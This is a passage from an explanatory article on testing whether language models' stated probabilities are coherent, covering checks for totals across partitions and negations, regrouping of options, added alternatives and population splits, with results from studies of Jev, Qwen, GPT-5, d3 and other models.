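A user can easily apply this remedy by copying the model's answer into a new conversation and asking for the probability that "the answer" is correct. This is much like the self-probing that worked best for GPT-4 in Xiong and colleagues' tests. The study covered only confidence in a single answer, so it does not show whether the remedy would also improve a top-k list or a distribution.

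### What speaks for each format

The table applies to models that haven't been specially trained to state their confidence. It includes asking a separate question about each outcome because that is the main alternative when a user needs a full distribution.

| Format | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence | It is cheap, does not disturb a calculation, and a user can ask for it in a new conversation | It is often far too high on hard questions |
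| Top-k list | It shows the main rivals and is usually better calibrated than one confidence | The numbers can contradict each other, and longer lists add little |
| Full distribution with a catch-all option | It has the lowest calibration error on most hard questions with one right answer | It can be too low on easy questions, reduces accuracy in maths, and does not suit questions with several correct answers |
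| A separate question for each outcome, then normalizing | It came closest to published probabilities in seven of eight models | It needs one query per outcome, and normalizing is wrong if several outcomes can be true |

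## Checking whether separately asked probabilities add up to one

When a user asks about each possible outcome separately, nothing forces the model's probabilities to add up to one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that forecasting systems built on language models query the model separately for each event and have no way of making related forecasts agree. Normalizing the answers makes them add up to one but discards the size of the original error, which shows how far to trust the numbers. Checking the total doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it also works for forecasts whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

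### Running the test

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used a version of this procedure:

1. Fix a partition. For the late flight, the main cause was bad weather, a late incoming aircraft or something else.
2. Describe the partition in the same words at the start of every prompt, and add that exactly one of the outcomes is true. Otherwise a total above one may only mean that the model thought two causes could both apply.
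3. Ask about each outcome in a fresh session: "Is it true that the main cause was bad weather?"
4. Ask about each negation in a fresh session: "Is it true that the main cause was not bad weather?" The shorter "Was the main cause not bad weather?" can sound like a leading question.
5. Send every question at least twice, to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.
6. Add up the answers over the partition, then add each outcome's answer to the answer for its negation. All of these totals should be one.

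Suppose a model gives the three causes probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.30, and their negations 0.51, 0.66 and 0.69. The causes sum to 1.15, but each cause and its negation sum to between 0.99 and 1.01. Support theory predicts this pattern for people. The negations are needed because a model that leans towards "yes" on every question also gives the three causes probabilities that sum to more than one.

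| Type of error | Outcome plus its negation | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Human pattern | 1 | above 1 |
| Every answer 0.05 too high | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Every answer 0.05 too low | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The amount by which people's totals exceed one depends on how much evidence a question offers for each option, so a test of a model should use many questions. They should be of the kind the user cares about and include some on which the model is uncertain. The test should report both the average signed error, which shows whether totals tend to be above or below one, and the average absolute error, which shows how far they are from one. Totals of 1.2 and 0.8 have an average signed error of zero but an average absolute error of 0.2.

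Each question should be asked in a fresh session because a model with its earlier answers in context can make the next one consistent with them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put related forecasting questions to models both in separate chats and within one chat, and treat agreement within one chat as the weaker requirement. Someone who will use the model in one long conversation should test it that way too, but consistency within a conversation is little evidence of consistency across separate sessions.

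### Allowing for noise

Random variation between calls raises the absolute error even if a model's answers are coherent on average. Li and colleagues estimate how much with a noise floor. If s and s′ are the two answers about an outcome, and n and n′ the two answers about its negation, then

noise floor = average of |(s − s′) + (n − n′)| / √2.

The difference between two noisy totals varies √2 times as much as a single noisy total, so dividing the difference by √2 gives the noise floor, the error that a coherent model with the same variation would show. Suppose the model gives "weather" 0.52 and then 0.50, and "not weather" 0.51 and then 0.49. The totals are 1.03 and 0.99, which differ by 0.04, so the noise floor is 0.04 / √2 ≈ 0.028. The first total is off by 0.03, which is about what noise alone would produce. Dividing by √2 is exact for normally distributed noise and approximate for answers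 rounded to two decimals.

The noise floor measures only how much answers vary between calls. Repeating a question would not reveal the errors that Costello and Watts's model describes, because those errors shift the average answer.

### Jev and Qwen on the same questions

Li and colleagues ran their test in September 2026 on Jev, which TypeSafe had released ten days earlier. Jev is a typed-decision model, which means that a developer sends it a text and a question of a declared type, and it returns probabilities instead of a written answer. For a yes-or-no question it returns the probability of "yes", and for a multiple-choice question it returns a distribution over the options. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe trains Jev so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% are right, and a recruitment company uses it to score 6,000 candidates for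 each job. Software acts on such probabilities directly, so when they contradict each other, the way a programmer phrased the question can change what happens to someone.

For comparison, the researchers used Qwen3.8-27B, a chat model with public weights, and switched off its step-by-step reasoning. They measured its probabilities in two ways. The first was the probability of "yes" as the first token of the model's answer, rescaled so that "yes" and "no" summed to one. For the second, the model wrote out a probability for each of the two answers.

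The 160 items came from two public datasets, and each had three possible labels. In 100 of them, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), contradicted it or did neither (neutral). One pair was a statement that routine screening for substance abuse requires emergency clinicians to feel responsible for the problem, and a claim that routine screening does nothing for prevention. Of 100 people who had labelled this pair, 60 chose contradiction, 37 neutral and 3 entailment. In the other 60 items, the model read passages from a medical study and decided whether they supported a "yes" or "no" answer to the research question, or were inconclusive.

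The researchers asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In the tenth, they asked the model to choose a label. For the written readout, they asked only whether each label applied and whether it did not apply.

| Result | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
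| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | about 1.03 |
| Average total for a label and its negation | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average absolute error of that second total | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Share of these pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both questions, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both questions, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Its noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its average error on negations, so random variation does not explain the result. Qwen's first-token probabilities summed to less than one on 132 items. A program that accepts a statement only if its probability is above 0.5 would have rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases.

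Qwen's written probabilities were inconsistent less often than Jev's, but the inconsistencies were larger. Qwen used only eight different values, and 0.05 and 0.95 made up 70% of its answers. If it writes 0.95 for both a statement and its negation, the total is 0.90 too high.

Differences in confidence might have made Jev look better, because answers near 0 or 1 leave less room for small errors. Li and colleagues therefore looked at the 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's first-token readout gave similar probabilities to a label. On these pairs Jev's error was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, a gap as large as before.

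Putting all ten questions in one request changed Jev's answers no more than repeating a question did. This is expected because Jev evaluates each question in a request independently. The result does not show that a chat model would give the same answers in one conversation as in ten separate ones.

### Which questions cause the error

Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so coherent answers average 1/3 across the questions that each ask about one label, whichever label is correct. They average 2/3 across the questions that each ask for the probability that one of the other two labels applies. Comparing a model's averages with these targets shows which kind of question produces the error.

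| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label either Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

Jev's main error is that the probabilities it states for single labels are 0.047 too high. This excess enters the sum once when a user adds the probabilities of a label and its negation, and three times when a user adds those of all three labels. The first sum is therefore much closer to one than the second, which is the pattern support theory predicts for people.

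Qwen's first-token probabilities are too low for all three kinds of question, and they fall furthest short for the statements that should get 2/3. For entailment, the average was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment", which add up to 0.53 instead of 1. The word "not" cannot be the main cause, because the "either Y or Z" questions, which do not contain it, did worse.

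The written probabilities for single labels averaged 0.342, close to the coherent value of one third, but only because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The average was about 0.30 for the sentence pairs and 0.41 for the medical items, so the three labels summed to about 0.91 and 1.22. A user who had tested only one dataset would have been wrong about the direction of the error on the other. For negations, the written probabilities were too high by 0.046 overall.

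Jev's errors were largest when it was unsure. Its average error on negations was 0.142 when the label's probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token errors for the same ranges were 0.296 and 0.272, so they were almost as large when it was confident as when it was unsure. Testing Jev only on easy questions would therefore have missed most of its errors.

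Jev's probability for a label differed by 0.091 on average between the yes-or-no question and the multiple-choice question. Normalizing the three yes-or-no answers to add up to one did not reduce the difference, which was then 0.096. The two formats therefore produce different judgments even when the totals match.

### Naming the alternatives

According to support theory, unpacking "not X" into "either Y or Z" should raise its probability. Li and colleagues found that it lowered the probability by 0.050 for Jev and by 0.063 for Qwen's first-token readout. Jev thus shows subadditivity without the unpacking effect that support theory uses to explain it.

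The test of unpacking was weak, however, because every prompt began by defining all three labels, so the alternatives had already been named when the question asked about "not X". These definitions make the test of the total fair, but they may also remove most of the difference between "not X" and "either Y or Z". Qwen's first-token readout was also less reliable for the "either Y or Z" questions. In 30% of them, "yes" and "no" together received less than 0.8 of the probability before rescaling, compared with 1.5% of the other yes-or-no questions.

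A second prediction did hold, this one from Rottenstreich and Tversky's version of support theory. It says that an unpacked description, such as "either Y or Z", can receive a lower probability than the sum of its parts judged separately. Jev gave "either Y or Z" 0.137 less than it gave Y and Z in total, and the gap in Qwen's first-token readout was 0.041. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) found a similar gap, averaging 11.5 percentage points, in models that answer questions about images. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) also found that Jev's probabilities for broad categories disagree with the totals for the specific labels inside them.

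### How far the results carry

The study used only two kinds of English text, one version of Jev, one chat model with its reasoning switched off, and one wording for each kind of question. Li and colleagues mention another audit of Jev in which negating a question caused no more inconsistency than rewording it did. Some of the inconsistency they measured may therefore be due to sensitivity to wording in general rather than to negation. A tester can check this by adding a paraphrase of each question and comparing the inconsistency caused by paraphrasing with that caused by negation.

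A model could pass every check without providing any information about the item, by answering 1/3 to every question about a single label and 2/3 to all the others. The researchers therefore also measured how often the label with the highest probability was correct. It was correct for 63.8% of items with Jev and 56.3% with Qwen's first-token readout, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The test is cheap enough to repeat on a user's own questions. The 3,360 calls to Jev cost less than eight US cents in total. With 160 items, the 95% confidence interval for Jev's average excess over the three labels ran from 0.123 to 0.159. Forty items would give an interval about twice as wide, which is still narrow enough to detect an error of this size.

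### GPT-5 and an American election

A reasoning model may do much better. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) repeated an experiment in which Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states. It matched each of 553 participants with a run of GPT-5 that began with a description of that person's age, sex, education and home state. The model then answered the same 78 questions as the participant, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some questions concerned one state, such as whether Trump would win Ohio, and others combined two states.

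The researchers treated a Biden win as the negation of a Trump win. The sum of GPT-5's two probabilities for a state differed from one by 0.00004 on average, equivalent to about seven one-percentage-point errors in 1,659 pairs. People's sums differed from one by 0.248 on average. This is an average of absolute errors, so people's sums may still average one.

GPT-5's near-perfect result for two hypotheses does not rule out subadditivity over three or more, because support theory predicts that the probabilities of two complementary hypotheses add up to one. The result for pairs of states is more informative because there are four possible outcomes: Trump wins both, Biden wins both, or each wins one in either of two ways. The sum of GPT-5's four probabilities differed from one by 0.001 on average, while the sum of people's differed by 1.25. Since a sum of probabilities cannot be negative, it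 can be at most 1 too low, so most of the human error must come from sums well above one.

On average, GPT-5 put Trump 84 percentage points ahead of Biden in Montana and 39 points behind in Michigan, so it did not reach this coherence by answering 50% everywhere. Its answers still weren't fully coherent. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events both happening, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of the events alone, which can't be correct. Humans made this error in 58.5% of their judgments.

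GPT-5 may have known who won the 2020 election, so the researchers also ran a version about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates. The share of impossible judgments fell to 12.9%, and the totals stayed about as accurate, so knowing the result does not explain the model's advantage over people.

The design limits what the study shows about separate answers, because the researchers let GPT-5 see its seven most recent questions and answers to imitate human memory. The six questions about single states came first, so the model could always see its answer about Trump or Biden when it reached the matching question about the other candidate. It may also have seen some of the related answers about pairs of states. The study therefore shows that GPT-5 can keep its answers consistent within a session, but not that it would do so if each question were asked in a new session. Reasoning does not guarantee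 coherence either. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which even models that reasoned at length often contradicted themselves across related forecasts.

### The first tests of older models

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models. These models are now outdated, but the method is still useful for events that do not form a simple partition. It uses combinations of probabilities that must equal zero for any events A and B. The researchers used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and had the models reply with only a number.

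Costello and Watts's rule from the research on people, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, has two positive and two negative terms. Other identities have more positive terms than negative ones:

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A but not B) + P(B but not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The last identity tests subadditivity directly, because it subtracts the probability of "A or B" from the sum of its three parts. In all four models, as in people, results were near zero for identities with equal numbers of positive and negative terms, above zero for those with one extra positive term, and higher still for those with two. The larger model in each family made smaller errors, but no model was fully coherent.

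Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian sampler, where N is the number of imagined cases and β the number of extra cases of each kind. If θ is the underlying probability, the average judgment is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

Each judgment therefore includes an extra β / (N + 2β), whatever the event. These extras cancel when an identity has as many negative terms as positive ones, and one is left over for each additional positive term. For example, if N = 8, β = 1, and the underlying probabilities are 0.50 for rain, 0.20 for cold without rain and 0.70 for rain or cold, the average judgments are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. The identity then gives 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10 instead of zero.

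The same model predicts how much the answers vary when someone repeats a question. With the values above, judgments of an event with an underlying probability of 0.50 have a standard deviation of 0.14, while an event that never appears among the imagined cases always gets 0.10. A graph of the variance against the average judgment is therefore shaped like an upside-down U. Zhu and Griffiths asked four language models each question five times and found this shape in all of them, as other researchers had in people.

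They conjecture that the resemblance comes from next-word training, because predicting the next word can be mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about whatever produced the text. This argument assumes that the order of the observations carries no information, which isn't strictly true of words. The results for the identities are also weak evidence for the Bayesian sampler in particular, because Costello and Watts's noise model predicts the same averages as the sampler, and a language model that answered 0.5 to every question would also produce larger errors on the identities with more positive terms.

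The formula fits part of what Li and colleagues measured in Jev two years later. If every answer is 0.72 times a coherent probability plus 0.14, the probabilities of the three labels sum to 1.14, and the average is 0.38 for a single label and 0.62 for "either Y or Z". These values are all very close to Jev's. But the formula also gives an average of 0.62 for "not X", where Jev averaged 0.67, and it allows no answer below 0.14, while Jev's answers went down to 0.01. Hedging towards one half could therefore explain some of Jev's averages, but not all of its answers.

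### Two opposite uses of "subadditivity"

Some studies use "subadditivity" for totals below one, the opposite of its meaning in support theory. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what percentage each of 11 expressions stands for, and compared the answers with earlier results from people. The percentages for "unlikely" and "likely" summed to about 96 for the models and 85 for people. For "improbable" and "probable", the totals were 91 and 84. Petridis and colleagues call these shortfalls subadditivity and link them to the research on unpacking.

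Their results also concern the meanings of words, not judgments about an event, so probability theory doesn't require the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" to sum to 100. A reader comparing studies should look at the totals and ignore the label.

### Which models and readouts show the human pattern

Of the current systems, Jev comes closest to the human pattern.

| Model and readout | Outcome plus its negation | Whole partition | Human pattern? |
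|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, returned probabilities | 1.05 | 1.14 over three outcomes | Mostly |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first-token | 0.74 | 0.71 over three outcomes | No, both totals are too low |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written | 1.05 | 0.91 or 1.22 over three outcomes, depending on the dataset | Not consistently |
| GPT-5, written, with recent answers in view | 1.00 | 1.00 over four outcomes | No |
| Six open-weight chat models, three readouts | not asked | above 1 on average over four outcomes | Unclear |
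| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, written (history) | not asked | parts exceed the whole | Yes, as far as tested |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked six open-weight models about each of four exam options in turn. The probabilities for the four options added up to well above one on average. The study did not also ask about the negation of each option, so we cannot distinguish subadditivity from a general lean towards "yes".

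In the same study, the researchers also tested base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, using the probability of the token "true". The base version of Gemma 3 4B had a calibration error of only 0.021 over all four options. Since one option in four is correct, its average probability must have been within 0.021 of 0.25, which puts the average total between 0.92 and 1.08. The instruction-tuned version in its chat format had an error of 0.655. A similar calculation puts the average totals of two other base models within 0.2 of one. The large excess in the chat versions of these three models therefore probably came from later training.

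Qwen's probabilities summed to well below one with one readout and slightly above one with another, so a test result applies only to the readout and form of question used. Li and colleagues advise against combining probabilities from different forms of question in one decision rule, and against treating separate yes-or-no answers as a distribution. For a partition, they suggest a multiple-choice question, whose probabilities sum to one by construction.

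## Checking whether regrouping the outcomes moves the probabilities

A multiple-choice question forces a model's probabilities to sum to one, but they can still be biased towards giving each option an equal share. As with the mechanics' fault trees, we can detect this bias only by asking about the same event with the outcomes grouped differently and comparing the answers.

### The test in numbers

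In this hypothetical example, the evidence supports a probability of 0.60 for outcome A. The model gives the evidence a weight of 0.7 and the even-split prior a weight of 0.3.

| Options in the question | Calculation | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| A, not A | 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1/2 | 0.570 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 1/4 | 0.495 |

A tester who knows only the two answers can recover the weight by dividing the change in the answer by the change in the even split:

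weight on the even split = (0.57 − 0.495) / (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.3.

The probability from the evidence is then (0.57 − 0.3 × 1/2) / 0.7 = 0.60. The same calculation on Ding and Feldman's averages for people gives weights of 0.15 for the hottest-day question, 0.31 for the job offer and 0.04 for the stock.

Some weight can always be calculated from two answers, so testing the formula requires a third partition. With eight outcomes, the formula predicts 0.42 + 0.3/8 ≈ 0.46, and an answer far from that would suggest some other cause. The formula also predicts the same drop of 0.075 whether the evidence supports 0.60 or 0.10 for A, because the evidence cancels out in the subtraction.

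Support theory also predicts a drop, because naming B, C and D brings to mind evidence that "not A" does not. Offering A against the single option "B, C or D" helps to separate the explanations, because it names every alternative but keeps the list at two entries, so an even split still gives A 1/2. If A's probability falls at this step, naming the alternatives caused the drop. If it falls only when B, C and D become separate entries, the longer list is the more likely cause, although the later version of support theory also allows for some drop there. A tester should not assume that the first step lowers A's probability, since Jev and Qwen moved in the opposite direction when Li and colleagues named the alternatives.

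### What else can move the answer

Two versions of a question differ in more than their partition, so the test needs controls:

- Ask each version with the options in several orders and average the answers, because position alone can move a probability.
- Use several wordings of each version, so that the result does not depend on one phrase.
- Send each question at least twice, as in the test of totals.
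- Include events that the model knows well. The even-split prior should have little weight there, as it does for people who know a subject. If the answers move just as much, the model is probably reacting to the format of the list.

Most of the questions should still be ones on which the model is unsure.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separates lasting inconsistency from noise by asking each question in three wordings. Applied to regrouping, the calculation is

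lasting shift = √(average of m² − σ²/3),

where m is the average shift of one question over its three wordings, and σ² is the variance between wordings, averaged over the questions. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains in an average of three. If A's probability falls by 0.10, 0.06 and 0.08 under three wordings of one question, the lasting shift is 0.079. If it falls by 0.10, rises by 0.08 and falls by 0.01, the expression under the root is negative, so noise alone can explain the changes.

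Rounding can hide a shift. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most confidences that models state on a scale from 0 to 100 fall on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. A model that writes only multiples of five would round 0.57 to 0.55 and 0.495 to 0.50, and the tester would calculate a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Averaging over many questions reduces this problem.

### Merged options in questions about images

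The vision study by Noh and colleagues comes closest to the test. It covers d3, a family of open decision models with 0.85 to 26 billion parameters. They work like Jev but can also read images.

The researchers took 1,050 questions with three to six options from seven benchmarks and asked each one with its options in three random orders. Then they twice joined two random options into one, and once divided all the options at random into fewer groups. For "How many curtains are in the image?", one regrouping changed the options from 2, 0, 3 and 1 to 3, "2 or 1" and 0. This produced 3,427 merged options. Only one of the original options can be right, so a merged option should receive the sum of its members' probabilities.

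In the smallest model, merged options received on average 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of their members' probabilities. In 31% of cases, the merged option received at least 5 points less than its most probable member alone, which is incoherent because an option can't be less probable than one of its members. When asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, the model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When "upper left" and "bottom right" were merged, it gave the merged option 0.31 and chose "center". The average shortfall was almost as large on questions the model had originally answered correctly (11.0 points) as on the others (12.2). In the largest model, the average shortfall was 5.4 points.

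A bias towards equal probabilities cannot explain these results. Merging options shortens the list, so an even split gives each remaining option a higher probability, and the formula always gives a merged option a higher probability than any of its members. The wording of the merged option must therefore be lowering its probability.

Noh and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts how much merging options changes the probabilities. They defined an option's strength as its probability divided by the total for the options that stay unmerged. If A has 0.60, B 0.10, C 0.20 and D 0.10, and A merges with B, then C and D total 0.30, so A has a strength of 2 and B has 0.33. Coherence requires "A or B" to have the sum of these strengths, 2.33, which gives it a probability of 0.70. The geometric mean of the two strengths is 0.82, which gives a probability of 0.45. In the smallest model, the geometric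 mean predicted the actual answers best and the sum predicted them worst. The model's probability for "A or B" seems to depend on how well the two descriptions fit on average, so merging a likely option with an unlikely one lowers its probability.

The researchers also measured the mismatch between two sets of answers, which is the share of probability that would have to move between options to make them agree. The smallest d3 model had a mismatch of 14.8 points. Three small Qwen chat models that read images had mismatches of 22 to 24 points, but their answers also differed by 23 to 25 points when only the order of the options changed. Without the control for order, a tester could have attributed these models' entire mismatch to the merging.

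### Fine-tuning, confidence and the CORE remedy

Fine-tuning the smallest model on correct answers made it more accurate but less coherent. It became more confident on each question separately, and it gave almost no probability to merged options that it did not choose. Temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule, improved calibration but barely changed the mismatch.

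| Smallest d3 model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Mismatch after merging, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60.8% | 0.056 | 14.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 60.8% | 0.019 | 14.6 |
| Average of two option orders | 61.3% | 0.047 | 14.2 |
| One yes-or-no question per option, then normalizing | 61.3% | 0.064 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 66.6% | 0.213 | 19.3 |
| The same on regrouped questions, anchored to the old answers | 69.0% | 0.023 | 9.4 |
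| CORE | 67.1% | 0.017 | 5.8 |

Noh and colleagues' own remedy, CORE, trains the model on regrouped versions of each question with a single set of target probabilities. The target for each original option is 0.7 times the untrained model's answer plus 0.3 times a slightly softened version of the correct answer. If the untrained model gives the right option A 0.60 and B 0.20 in a list of four, the targets are about 0.71 and 0.14, and the target for "A or B" is their sum, 0.85. During training, the model samples answers and earns a reward of

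r = ln(target probability) − ln(model's probability).

The reward is positive when the model gives an option too little probability. The second term is essential because, in trial runs without it, merged options that did not contain the right answer ended up with 3.7 to 5.2 times the sum of their members' probabilities.

CORE left the average probability of the top option almost unchanged, at 63.8% compared with 63.7%, so the mismatch did not shrink just because the model became less confident. For software that accepts an option when its probability exceeds 0.5, the decision on a merged option contradicted the answers to the original question in 18.6% of cases before training and 7.4% afterwards. Across the five model sizes, CORE reduced the mismatch from 10.2–16.4 points to 4.1–5.8 points and raised accuracy by 3.2–6.3 points.

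The gains carry over only partly to other wordings and datasets. After training on the wording "X or Y", the mismatch was 6.7 points with "either X or Y" but 11.7 with "X / Y", compared with 17.9 before training. When the training questions came from a different dataset, the mismatch was 8.3 points. Noh and colleagues also chose CORE's settings in earlier experiments on the same evaluation questions, so the figures may somewhat overstate the gains. CORE requires access to the model's weights. Someone who uses a model through a paid service can instead ask about the original options and add up the stated probabilities, provided they know which options belong together.

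### Broad categories in place of lists

Every merged option in the vision study listed its members. A broad category, such as "left half" instead of "upper left or lower left", is a harder case. Joy tested it by giving 2,500 short texts to Jev and to Laya, an open decision model with about 421 million parameters. One question asked for a broad category, such as the general subject of a customer's request, and another asked the model to choose directly among all the specific labels.

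The average mismatch between a category's probability and the total probability of its labels was 22 to 35 points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 42 to 69 points for Laya. Laya's software adjusts its confidence by different amounts for short and long lists, which may explain some of its larger mismatch.

One of the datasets, CLINC150, has ten categories with 15 labels each, so an even split gives each category 1/10 whether it is over the 150 labels or the ten categories. A pull towards equal shares with a fixed weight would therefore produce no mismatch on this dataset, but Jev's mismatch was at least 22 points. Here too, the descriptions seem to matter more than the number of entries.

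Joy also reconstructed each label's probability by multiplying the probability of its category by the probability of the label within that category. On CLINC150, this lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. On another dataset, it raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points but also increased its calibration error from 0.046 to 0.124. The partition that gives better answers therefore depends on the model, and a user needs some questions with known answers to identify it.

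### Adding options to the list

Adding a plainly wrong option should not change how the model compares the others. Choice theorists call this rule independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested it on Jev with 299,463 calls, using hypotheses published in advance.

Most of their items were messages from customers, and the labels were possible intentions behind each message. The researchers first offered only the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added other labels. They focused on 647 items where both original labels had a reasonable chance. They measured the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's. A change of 0.2 turns an even split into 55% against 45%, and a change of 1 turns it into 73% against 27%.

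Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the two original labels by more than random variation did. On the customer messages, adding an unrelated news topic typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, even though the topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. Adding a label similar to one of the original two shifted them by 0.24 to 0.32. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the message, the typical shift was about 1, and accuracy over all the items fell from 85.3% to 81.4%.

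These results also limit how much weight Jev could give to an even-split prior. With a weight of 0.3, the prior alone would give an unrelated third option 0.3/3 = 0.10, a hundred times what Jev gave it. In the list of 255, the prior would give the 253 added options 0.30 in total, whereas Jev gave the unrelated ones 0.068. Jev evidently does not assign an equal share to every entry. The experiment doesn't rule out a pull toward an even split among options that are all plausible, the case psychologists studied in people.

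One of the additions comes closer to testing partition dependence. The researchers listed a paraphrase of the wrong answer next to the original, which splits one possibility into two entries. This should not change the correct label's average probability, which fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. By the formula, the weight on the even split would be (0.656 − 0.640) / (1/2 − 1/3) ≈ 0.10. This estimate is rough because Jev gave the paraphrase only about a third of the two wordings' combined probability, so it did not treat them as equivalent.

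A model that follows the rule about irrelevant alternatives perfectly would fail this paraphrase test. If every option keeps a fixed strength, a second wording of the wrong answer gets as much weight as the first, and the probability of the correct label falls from 0.656 to about 0.49. Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option without seeing the others, came close to this behaviour. Its odds between two options hardly moved when the researchers added a third, but a paraphrase of the wrong answer took a large share of the probability from the right one. Testers should therefore check the effect of adding a new option separately from the effect of repeating or dividing an old one.

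Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option. The answers then barely depended on the list of options, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking the multiple-choice question. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% with the yes-or-no questions and 84.9% with the multiple-choice question.

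Similar effects appear in other models. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the added-option test on an open decision model and concluded that a user who reads one probability needs to know which options were listed. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which an option is removed from a survey question about how important family is. A model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. When "not at all important", which had received very little probability, is removed, the figures might become 75% and 15%. Removing an option should not lower the probability of any other, so redistributing the removed option's share cannot explain the fall from 84% to 75%.

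### Splitting a population into groups

Regrouping also applies to the people or cases that a question is about. If 40% of a population is under 40, and a model estimates that 70% of the younger group and 40% of the older group support a policy, its estimate for everyone should be

0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.52.

This is the law of total probability. If the model answers 0.60 when asked about the whole population, its estimates contradict each other.

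Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested frontier models this way in several domains. They split a population in two, then split each group again, and so on, to form a tree. At each level they described the groups to the model, asked for estimates, weighted the answers by group size and added them up. The totals often differed between levels. When the models answered as members of a described group, estimates built from smaller groups often matched data from real people better than a direct estimate for the whole population. The researchers call this the macro fallacy. It persisted when they changed the tree or the task. They recovered part of the improvement through prompting, without explicitly adding up the groups.

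The models' answers about everyone therefore seem not to use all the information the models contain about the groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), an earlier study with a similar design, also found inconsistencies between levels of grouping. It divided Americans by sex, then also by race, education and religion, and weighted the groups with data from an election survey.

Potash applied the law to single events. In one type of question, a model read reports about a claim and each source's track record. In separate calls, it then gave the probability of the claim, the probability that one source was careful, the probability of the claim if that source was careful, and the probability of the claim if it was careless. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the probabilities calculated from its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude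 Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had lasting inconsistencies equivalent to about 7 to 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

All seven models were nearly consistent on synthetic questions that stated every number, because those needed only a calculation. A regrouping test should therefore use questions that require some judgment. Within each model, answers tended to be less accurate when the gap between the direct and combined answers was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When Gemini's two answers clearly disagreed, the one combined from separate cases was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error. The advantage that Wolf and colleagues found for small groups therefore does not justify splitting every question into cases.

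### Estimates of population

Separate estimates can be inconsistent with each other, which is easier to see with counts. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models for the population of census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and separately for the population of the block groups that make up each tract. The block groups' total differed from the model's own figure for the tract by a median of 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7. Random variation would have produced at most 6.4%. More reasoning made GPT-6.1 Sol's answers more repeatable but did not reduce the inconsistency.

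The models pulled each estimate towards a typical size for that kind of area. This is sensible when a model is uncertain about a single area, but the effect adds up when several estimates are summed. The sums of GPT-6.1 Sol's block-group estimates were 1% below its estimates for the whole tract in tracts with two block groups and 33% above them in tracts with five, although the sample contained only two tracts with five. This resembles the even-split account of people's judgments, with a typical population in place of 1/n.

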